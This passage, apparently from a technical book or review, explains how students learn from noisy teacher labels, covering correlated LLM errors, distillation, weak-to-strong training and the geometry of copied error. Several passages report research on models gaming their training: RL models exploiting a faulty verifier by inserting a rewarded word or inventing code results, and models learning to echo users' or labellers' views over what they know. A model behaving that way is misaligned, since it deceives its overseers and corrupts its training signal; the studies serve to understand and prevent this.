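For independent voters, the correlation ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as *N* grows. When ρ is positive, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes, the variance levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. With a correlation of 0.391, any number of models is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

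The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors, even when they could use the correct answers. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be disputable. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

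When a question has more than two possible answers, wrong votes do less harm if they are spread across different answers, but language models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set (33% expected by chance) and 42% in the other (13% expected by chance). More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong.

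On questions about Colombian law, models shared so many errors that their majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

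If there is a fraction β of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote among the models can score above 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, which makes β about 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together. The limit applies to choosing among the models' answers, so a student could still be right on an input that every teacher mislabelled, if it treats that input like others that most of them labelled correctly.

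Choosing teachers that differ helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models that appeared to differ in how they were made with less diverse groups that were equally capable. The more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It was largest, at 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. On that test, however, the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

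### Copies of one network

The teachers can also be copies of one network, if training makes them err on different inputs. *Knowledge Distillation* (Kaplun, Malach and colleagues, 2022) trained 18-layer networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% class-dependent label noise, so that, for example, one cat in five was labelled "dog". The networks memorised these labels and made the same kind of error on new photographs, labelling up to 20% of the cats as dogs.

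A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, shows how teachers' errors can differ. If a fifth of the training cats are labelled "dog", about a fifth of new cats will have a mislabelled nearest neighbour, but a classifier trained on other photographs will mislabel different cats. In practice, Kaplun and colleagues found that they could train the networks on overlapping or even identical data, with different random starting values. Each network's errors on new images are fixed, but they vary enough across networks for a vote to remove many of them.

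The networks then labelled images from CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, and new students learned from those labels. These are the accuracies on the original test images:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One noisy teacher | 81.3% |
| Majority vote of ten noisy teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one noisy teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten noisy teachers, one chosen at random per image | 90.0% |
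| Student of the majority vote of ten noisy teachers | 90.2% |
| Student of ten teachers trained on clean labels | 93.4% |

A student trained by one teacher outperformed that teacher by 5.5 percentage points, so a second teacher wasn't needed for much of the gain. Labelling each image with one of ten teachers, chosen at random, added another 3.2 points. This worked almost as well as labelling every image by majority vote, which requires ten labels per image instead of one. The student trains on many similar images labelled by different teachers, which in effect combines their labels as a majority vote would.

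Kaplun and colleagues also proved that a vote of enough such teachers recovers the correct labels. The number of teachers their proof requires grows like 1/γ², where γ is the correct label's lead over its nearest rival in the original noisy data. The same inverse-square growth applies to random label noise, and in both cases the correct label must be more common than any other. If 60% of the cats in the training data had been labelled "dog", the ten networks would mostly have agreed on "dog", and the vote would have made the error more common.

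### Several responses from one teacher

A company with only one teacher could ask it to label each message five times. If the teacher samples its answers and is right with probability 0.7 on every message, the majority label is right 83.7% of the time, as with five independent teachers. But if the teacher's errors are all self-consistent, it repeats the same mistakes in all five sets of labels, and the majority label is still right only 70% of the time.

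Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separated these two parts of a teacher's error for linear regression, where the labels are numbers. Each response is the teacher's fixed answer plus random noise with variance σ², so the mean of *k* responses has noise variance σ²/*k*. Putting this into their formula for the student's expected squared error gives

*B* + *c*σ²/*k* + *v*.

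*B* is the average squared difference between the teacher's fixed answers and the truth, *c* depends on the training and test inputs, and *v* is the noise in the test answers. Only the middle term contains *k*. If *B* is 4, *c*σ² is 10 and *v* is zero, the expected error is 14 with one response per input, 6 with five and 4.1 with a hundred, and it never falls below 4 however many responses are used.

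The factor *c* is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training inputs. One response to each of 5,000 similar messages would therefore reduce the noise about as much as five responses to each of 1,000. Repeated responses are most useful when new inputs are scarce.

Cui and Pei also tested averaging several teacher responses with language models, using GPT-2 as the teacher and a smaller version of it as the student on biomedical questions. When they averaged five teacher responses per question instead of using one, the average similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.365. They measured similarity with a text-comparison model, and an answer can be similar to the reference without being correct.

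The same calculation extends to several teachers. Suppose teacher *j* answers input *x* with the truth plus three errors: *b*(*x*), which all the teachers share, *d*ⱼ(*x*), which is that teacher's own, and noise that changes with every response. Let the teachers' own errors average zero across the population they come from, with variance σ²_d, and let the noise have variance σ²_ε. If these errors are independent, the mean of *k* responses from each of *m* teachers has expected squared error

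*b*(*x*)² + σ²_d/*m* + σ²_ε/(*mk*).

Collecting more responses per teacher reduces only the last term, and adding teachers reduces the last two, but neither reduces *b*(*x*)². If *b* is 2, σ²_d is 4 and σ²_ε is 10, a single response has an expected squared error of 18. Averaging a hundred responses from one teacher reduces it to 8.1, while averaging ten responses from each of ten teachers reduces it to 4.5, close to the minimum of 4.

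When teachers give labels instead of numbers and share a tendency to be wrong, adding more teachers can make the majority label less accurate. If each teacher independently has a 30% chance of labelling a message in Swiss German correctly, the majority of five is right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost never right.

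## Errors the student can predict

The second premise of the averaging argument is that the student can't predict which labels are wrong. This held by design in the experiments with randomly labelled digits, but it may not hold when the teacher is a model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this most directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones.

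### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how people could train future AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. All their language models had already gone through *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned the weak model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned one copy of a strong model on these pseudo-labels and another on correct labels. Training the strong model on the weak model's labels is called *weak-to-strong training*.

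They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (clean-label student − teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on correct labels.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had needed about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their teachers almost everywhere, though by very different amounts:

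| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

In chess, PGR fell as the student model got larger. Some strong models even solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on labels from very weak teachers than they did before.

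Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student learned in pretraining. A strong model may already distinguish right from wrong answers to science questions, so the labels only need to specify the task. In terms of the averaging argument, pretraining gives the student features that follow the task closely, and a weak teacher's mistakes may look scattered when the student groups inputs by those features.

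Several results support this. With five correct examples in a prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after fine-tuning. On chatbot replies, extra training on the text of the conversations, without any information about which reply people preferred, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A simple classifier, trained with correct labels to read the answers from the strong model's internal activations, reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though many of those labels were wrong.

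One objection is that the GPT-4 models may have seen these questions in pretraining. To address this, the researchers had AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, label photographs for a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate and its student 64.2%, while the same student reached 74.9% with correct labels. That is a PGR of about 0.42, so a student doesn't need to have seen the answers before to outperform its teacher.

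### Equal error rates, different results

To isolate the effect of predictability, Burns and colleagues built a case where the student could reproduce its teacher exactly. They fed science questions to a medium-sized language model and recorded its activations, a long list of numbers for each question. They then trained *linear probes* on these activations, which are classifiers that multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Each teacher used only the first *k* numbers and its student used more, so the student could copy the teacher perfectly by setting its extra weights to zero. The teachers learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then gave hard labels to another 13,000.

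The students barely improved on their teachers. On test questions, they agreed with the teachers much more often than the teachers were right, which shows that they had learned the mistakes along with the rest of the rule. They didn't match the teachers perfectly, probably because their training data was limited and training mildly penalized large weights.

The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct labels and flipped some of them at random to match the teachers' error rates. This changed only which questions had wrong labels. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

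A third test combined the two kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 numbers. A student that used the whole list recovered roughly the accuracy that the teacher had before the flips. For example, if the teacher is right on 75% of questions and a random 20% of its labels are flipped, the labels are then right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. A student that learns the teacher's original rule scores 75%, ten points higher than its labels, without correcting any of the teacher's own mistakes.

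This result also suggests why one of their remedies failed. They added random noise to language models' weak labels, hoping to make the teacher harder to imitate. The students did reproduce the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but they didn't end up more accurate. Random noise averages out, but the systematic error remains. Linear models make it possible to calculate how much remains because, as Li and Cai emphasise, a linear student copies the part of the error that it can represent.

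On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels with identical error rates. One set came from a real weak model. For the other five, they started from correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong:

| Which labels were wrong | What a student could use to predict them |
|---|---|
| The weak model's own mistakes | The weak model's way of reading the question |
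| A random selection | Nothing |
| Those of the longest questions | Length |
| Those of the shortest questions | Length |
| Those on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident | Its own uncertainty |
| Those that this strong model got right most confidently | Its own confidence |

PGR and the course of training both varied widely between the six sets. Students trained on the weak model's labels often became more accurate at first and then began to learn its errors. They learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, since length is easy for a language model to detect. When the errors were random, accuracy often improved throughout training and the students didn't learn the errors.

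### Overfitting to the teacher

A student that memorises random errors learns them one at a time, usually over many passes through the data. Students trained on weak models' answers could overfit in less than one pass, before seeing any example twice. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its test accuracy, measured against the correct labels, often rose and then fell during that first pass. It was learning a general rule that predicted the teacher's answers to new questions too.

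This makes it hard to know when to stop training. The noisy labels are good enough for choosing a stopping point when the noise is uniform and random, but they become misleading when the errors are predictable. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, and about 0.10 higher than using the weak labels to choose when to stop. But finding that point requires correct labels, which someone relying on a weak teacher doesn't have.

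Two other remedies for random noise, dropout and training only a small set of added parameters, also brought no significant improvement here. Both make it harder for the student to store thousands of separate exceptions, but a teacher's mistakes may follow from a few simple rules.

How often the student agrees with the teacher shows how many errors it has copied. Suppose the task has two possible answers and the teacher is right with probability *a*. Let the student give the teacher's answer on a share *c* of the questions that the teacher got right, and on a share *m* of those it got wrong. Then

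accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*),

agreement = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*m*.

Consider a teacher that is right on 70 of 100 questions. If the student keeps 67 of those right answers, copies 18 of the 30 mistakes and corrects the other 12, it is right on 79 questions and agrees with the teacher on 85. A perfect student would agree with this teacher only on the 70 questions the teacher got right. Burns and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often well above the teacher's accuracy, so the students must have been copying mistakes even when they were more accurate than their teachers.

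The early rise in accuracy also occurs when the teacher is a large language model and the student a small specialised one. In 2023, *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* reported that, midway through distillation, such students were more accurate than their training labels. As with random label noise, the student seems to first learn what most of the labels have in common. The paper's training method, which exploits this, outperformed the large model by about 5% with the help of only 50 human labels.

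The research group EleutherAI offers a useful way to think about the later decline. The labels are better evidence for the teacher's rule than for the truth, because the teacher's rule fits every label. The student resists only because pretraining has made the true rule much more plausible to it from the start. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the best a student can do while believing the true rule is to give each label's correct answer a probability of 0.8. Its predictions then cost an average of

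−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

per label, compared with zero for a perfect copy of the teacher. Even if the student initially favours the true rule by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1,400 labels are enough to cancel that advantage (1,000/0.72). Real training only loosely resembles this calculation, but it explains why more data, which helps against random errors, can hurt when the student can represent the teacher's rule. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that a student trained directly on unlimited weak labels would imitate its teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

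### Larger students and easier imitation

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher less often than smaller ones did on questions the teacher got wrong, although all of them were trained to match its answers. One might expect the reverse, because a larger student can represent more rules and so could copy more of the teacher's mistakes. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

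They doubt that this will last when people are the teachers. Pretraining gave their students little reason to learn what errors a small language model makes, but it does teach a model what people write, including their misconceptions and the kinds of argument that persuade them. A very capable model might therefore easily predict which answer a human labeller would approve, and learn to give that answer even when it knows a better one.

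To test an extreme version of this, the researchers made the teacher's errors trivial to predict by adding the weak model's label to every prompt as an opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students still had their knowledge from pretraining, but they could fit the training labels almost perfectly by repeating the opinion in the prompt, which shows that a student's knowledge alone is not enough to keep it from copying errors. Human errors will rarely be this easy to predict from the input, so this is a worst case.

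### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks was an added *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers. For a task with two possible answers, let *f*(*x*) be the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and *f*_w(*x*) the weak teacher's. The student's own hard label, *f̂*(*x*), is 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

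*L* = (1 − α) CE(*f*(*x*), *f*_w(*x*)) + α CE(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*)),

where CE is the cross-entropy. This is equivalent to training the student on one combined label,

(1 − α) *f*_w(*x*) + α *f̂*(*x*).

The weight α on the student's own label starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's own label is "yes", the combined label rises from 0.3, which favours "no", to 0.65 at α = 0.5 and 0.825 at α = 0.75. Once α is above 0.5, the combined label always favours the student's answer. In effect, the student learns what the task is from the teacher's labels, then trains increasingly on its own answers. The threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which stops the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time but requires knowing roughly how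 common each answer is.

With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mostly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few cases, agreement with the teacher fell below the student's accuracy. By the formulas above, that happens only when *m* is less than one half, so these students copied fewer than half of the mistakes they could have copied. For smaller students, the confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary training. When the teacher's label was in the prompt, the confidence loss raised the average PGR only to 0.046, although it helped noticeably on several tasks.

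EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.135). Relabelling the data with the student and training a fresh copy didn't consistently help, and removing examples whose labels looked suspicious generally made results worse. The student's gain over its teacher therefore seems robust, but the evidence for the confidence loss comes mainly from OpenAI's experiments with larger models.

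A predictable error can also be an advantage, if the developer models it explicitly. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had teams of Claude agents search for better methods of weak-to-strong training, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe. One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of input and combines its label with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher's label is "no". If the teacher is wrong 5% of the time on such inputs, the probability of "yes" falls to

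0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

If the teacher is wrong 45% of the time, the probability stays at about 0.77. The student thus follows the teacher only where the teacher is reliable.

This method reached a PGR of 0.78 at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and the agents' best method reached 0.97. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached at most 0.23. However, the agents could have their predictions scored against the correct labels as often as they liked, which helps in choosing a method and isn't possible when nobody has correct labels. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They think the strong model's own judgments, at least as they had measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

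### Learning from the background

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that holds in the training data but doesn't determine the right answer. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, 95% of the training pictures show water birds in front of water or land birds in front of land. A model trained on them tends to rely on the background, so it makes predictable mistakes when the bird and background don't match.

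Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, separately varied the share of mismatched pictures in the teacher's and the student's training data, using four image datasets and up to ten pairs of vision models. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's gain over its teacher grew as the student's pictures became more balanced. But when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the gain was largest when the student's pictures were equally unbalanced, and it shrank as they became more balanced. Balancing data is a common remedy for spurious correlations, but balancing the student's data here also meant that the teacher labelled more of the pictures it tends to get wrong.

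Their theory reproduces this in linear regression. In the simplest case, teacher and student represent the background in entirely different ways and the student has unlimited pseudo-labels. Let *s*ₜ and *s*ₛ be the shares of mismatched examples in the teacher's and the student's data, and let half of the test examples be mismatched. Apart from a common factor, the expected errors are

teacher: *p* + *D*(½ − *s*ₜ)²

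student: 1 + *D*(*s*ₛ − *s*ₜ)².

*D* measures how far apart the two groups of examples are, and *p*, which is at least 2, grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation. If *s*ₛ equals *s*ₜ, the student always has the lower error. But with *p* = 2, *D* = 20, *s*ₜ = 0.4 and *s*ₛ = 0.1, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8, and more pseudo-labels would not change that. This is because a fitted rule is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to, and the student learns the teacher's rule at the average of the student's own data.

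Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with a label less, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, this selection tended to remove mismatched pictures, whose labels were most likely to be wrong.

Developers can tell the student about an error, but only if they know what the error is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct, while deliberately rewarding it for agreeing with the user. In one version, each training prompt also stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with prompts saying that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a description that never appeared in training. The model wrongly approved the user's answer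 in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method is unreliable so far, since the model didn't learn the distinction in three of the nine training runs.

### When a verifier gives the rewards

In reinforcement learning, the teacher is often a *verifier*, a program or model that checks each answer and decides whether to reward it. Suppose it rewards wrong answers with probability ρ₊ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ₋, whatever else the answers contain. The probability of a reward is then higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one by (1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, the same factor that appears in the theory of noisy labels. With error rates of 20% and 30%, the signal is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. In the mathematical model of Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, such errors slow learning without changing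 where it ends, provided the factor is positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly just slow learning, although they can lower final accuracy when training time is limited. Systematic errors can do far more damage, because the model can change its answers to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound calculations, and their accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When it was "python", they learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. A verifier that rejected correct answers in one format only delayed learning, since the models learned to avoid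 that format. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, because once a model finds an error that gets it rewarded, it learns to trigger that error more often.

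## Which part of a teacher's error the student absorbs

Suppose the phone company wants a score for how likely each customer is to leave, instead of a yes or no. If the teacher scores messages in Swiss German dialect too high, a student that reads only English translations mostly can't copy that error, but it can copy a mistake about messages that name a competitor. When the labels are numbers and the student is a linear model, we can use geometry to calculate exactly how much of the teacher's error the student copies.

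### Splitting the error in two

Let *u* be +1 if a message names a competitor and −1 if it doesn't, and let *v* be +1 if the customer wrote in dialect and −1 otherwise. Suppose *u* and *v* are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so their product averages to zero. If the true score is 3*u* and the teacher gives 4*u* + 2*v*, its error is *u* + 2*v*, and its mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5.

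A student that receives only *u* as input and minimises squared error will learn 4*u*, the best fit to these labels. Its error is *u*, with a mean square of 1. The student copies all of the teacher's error about competitors and none of the error about dialect.

In the general case, each function *h* of the input is a vector. Its squared length ‖*h*‖² is the average of *h*(*x*)² over all inputs, and two functions are perpendicular if their product averages to zero. The student can represent a set of functions *S*, and adding or rescaling members of *S* gives another member, as in linear regression on fixed features. With unlimited pseudo-labels and squared error, the student learns the member of *S* closest to the labels, which is their *orthogonal projection* onto *S*. *Ph* denotes the projection of a function *h*, and *Qh* denotes the remainder, which is perpendicular to everything in *S*.

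If the truth is *f* and the teacher gives *g* = *f* + *e*, the student learns *Pg* = *Pf* + *Pe*. Its error is therefore

*Pg* − *f* = *Pe* − *Qf*.

These two pieces are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add:

student's squared error = ‖*Qf*‖² + ‖*Pe*‖²

teacher's squared error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

gain over the teacher = ‖*Qe*‖² − ‖*Qf*‖².

The student copies all of the inside part of the teacher's error, *Pe*, which is called the predictable error, and none of the outside part, *Qe*. If every label were correct, the student would still have an error of ‖*Qf*‖², the *clean-label floor*. The student is more accurate than its teacher exactly when ‖*Qe*‖² is larger than this floor.

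If *S* contains both the truth and everything the teacher can represent, the outside part and the floor are both zero, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. Burns and colleagues' linear probes came close to this.

### Equal label errors, unequal students

A teacher's accuracy depends only on the sum of the inside and outside parts, so it doesn't determine how good the student will be. In the case that Li and Cai constructed, the clean-label floor is 2 and two teachers have squared errors of 8 and 2, which average 5. Each teacher's error lies entirely inside or entirely outside the student's space:

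| Version | Teacher's squared error | Position of the error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Outside | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| A | 2 | Inside | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| B | 8 | Inside | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| B | 2 | Outside | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The students' errors average 3 in version A and 6 in version B. In version A, the less accurate teacher produces the better student, because the student can't represent that teacher's large error.

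This affects how a company should combine several teachers. Suppose one teacher has a squared error of 1 inside the student's space and 9 outside it, a second teacher has 4 inside and none outside, and their errors are uncorrelated. The most accurate combined labels give the first teacher a weight of 2/7, since its total error is 10 and the other's is 4. A student trained on those labels ends about 2.12 above its floor. With a weight of 4/5 on the first teacher, the student ends 0.8 above its floor. Li and Cai proved that the ratio between two such figures can be arbitrarily large, so the most accurate labels can produce a much worse student than less accurate labels would.

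### Disagreement after training

A student that can't copy part of its teacher's error will still disagree with the teacher's labels after training. The average squared disagreement is called the *misfit*. In the example with *u* and *v*, the teacher answers 4*u* + 2*v* and the student answers 4*u*, so the misfit is 4. The student's error is also lower than the teacher's by exactly 4.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version, in which *S* only has to be convex: if it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. If *S* also contains the truth and the student fits the labels as closely as any member of *S* can, then

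student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

To see why, let *s* be the trained student and consider moving it a small step towards the truth, to *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*). This function is also in *S*, so it can't fit the labels better than *s* does. For small *t*, that is possible only if the average of (*f* − *s*)(*s* − *g*) is at least zero. The teacher's squared error is

‖*f* − *g*‖² = ‖*f* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *g*‖² + 2 × average of (*f* − *s*)(*s* − *g*),

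so it is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues tested this on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. The student was a standard-sized BERT model pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were much smaller models with far less pretraining. The gain closely matched the misfit. On one dataset, they ranked eight students by the predicted limit on their error, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest limit, 0.90, also had the lowest true error, 1.07. All eight true errors were 0.04 to 0.17 above their predicted limits, which is possible because the student couldn't represent the truth exactly and had limited data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, with an additional error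 term when the student's set of functions isn't convex.

A company can measure misfit without any correct labels, but misfit alone doesn't show whether the student has improved. In the projection formulas, misfit equals ‖*Qf* + *Qe*‖², which mixes the teacher's outside error with the part of the truth that the student can't represent. If the teacher is perfect, the student is worse than the teacher by the full misfit. Charikar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the roles of their strong and weak models, after which the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher. The larger network wasn't always the stronger one. With very little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one, and training it on the smaller network's labels lost accuracy.

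### Other ways to filter error

A projection either keeps a direction completely or removes it. Many training methods instead keep a fraction *r* of what the labels contain in each direction. If the truth has size *a* in some direction and the teacher's error has size *b*, the student's error there is

*r*(*a* + *b*) − *a* = *rb* − (1 − *r*)*a*.

When *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, the average squared error is *r*²*b*² + (1 − *r*)²*a*², where *a*² and *b*² stand for averages. This is smallest when *r* = *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). With *a*² = 9 and *b*² = 4, keeping 9/13 of the label reduces the squared error from 4 to about 2.8. Even a student that can represent all of the teacher's error can therefore improve on the teacher by shrinking the directions where the label contains much error and little truth.

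Training these students on clean labels doesn't always give the lowest error. In an example from Li and Cai, the correct answer is 1 and the student halves every label. With a clean label the student answers ½, but if the teacher wrongly answers 2, it correctly answers 1.

*Ridge regression* shrinks directions by adding a penalty to the loss, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculated what happens when teacher and student both use it on large random datasets. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and its best λ equals the noise variance times the ratio of features to examples. If the teacher's λ is at or above this value, the student never beats it. If the teacher's λ is lower, the teacher has fitted some of the noise, and the student can remove part of it with its own penalty. When the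 student has more examples than features, any small enough positive λ lets it beat the teacher. When it has fewer examples than features, it can beat the teacher only if a further condition holds and its λ falls within a limited range.

Moniri and Hassani showed that a student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if it has a separate penalty on each feature, with lighter penalties on the features that matter for the task. They suggest that a suitable architecture or better pretraining could give a real model a similar advantage.

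Early stopping also acts as a filter, because gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, with a student wider than its teacher. In the most favourable case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. This matches the best rate that an earlier proof allows. At other stopping times, or when the true function is more complicated, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

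None of these filters can add information missing from the teacher's labels. In the regression models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student copies the teacher's error in full in the directions it learns and suppresses the error in the others. When the teacher can't represent part of the truth, adding pseudo-labels doesn't remove the resulting limit on the student, even if the student could have learned that part from clean labels.

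### A student with no advantage

All of these students have something their teachers lack, such as different features, a better penalty or an earlier stopping point. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can outperform its teacher without any such advantage. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same *p* features, no penalty and no early stopping. The teacher learns from *n* noisy labels, where *n* is smaller than *p*, and the student learns from the teacher's answers to *m* new inputs.

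If *m* is at least *p*, the student's data determine every weight, so the student copies the teacher exactly. If *m* is smaller, many sets of weights fit all the pseudo-labels, and the student takes the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The student therefore keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions spanned by the *m* inputs. The inputs tend to point in directions of high variance, so the student keeps more of the teacher's weights in those directions.

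Whether this helps depends on where the teacher's error lies. If every feature has the same variance, the limit on *m* removes truth and error in equal proportion, so the student can't outperform the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore studied features whose variance falls steadily, as 1/*i*^α for the *i*-th feature. In simulations with 400 features, α = 1.8 and a teacher trained on 200 examples, the student began to outperform its teacher at about 17 pseudo-labels, close to the 15 that their theory predicts. Its advantage shrank towards zero as *m* approached 400. With α = 2.2 and the same noise, the student needed about 38 pseudo-labels to outperform its teacher.

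The student's success here depends on limited data. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar result in experiments on distilling language models, where adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. In another model they studied, where teacher and student have different random features, the student did need more features than its teacher, and either the number of its features or the number of pseudo-labels could act as the filter.

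### Does it help if student and teacher differ?

Under the projection formulas, a teacher is better if the student can't reproduce its errors. A company can't see which functions a large language model can learn from the teacher's labels, but it can compare the student's mistakes with the teacher's before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether this comparison predicts how much the student will gain.

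They measured similarity as

κ = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀).

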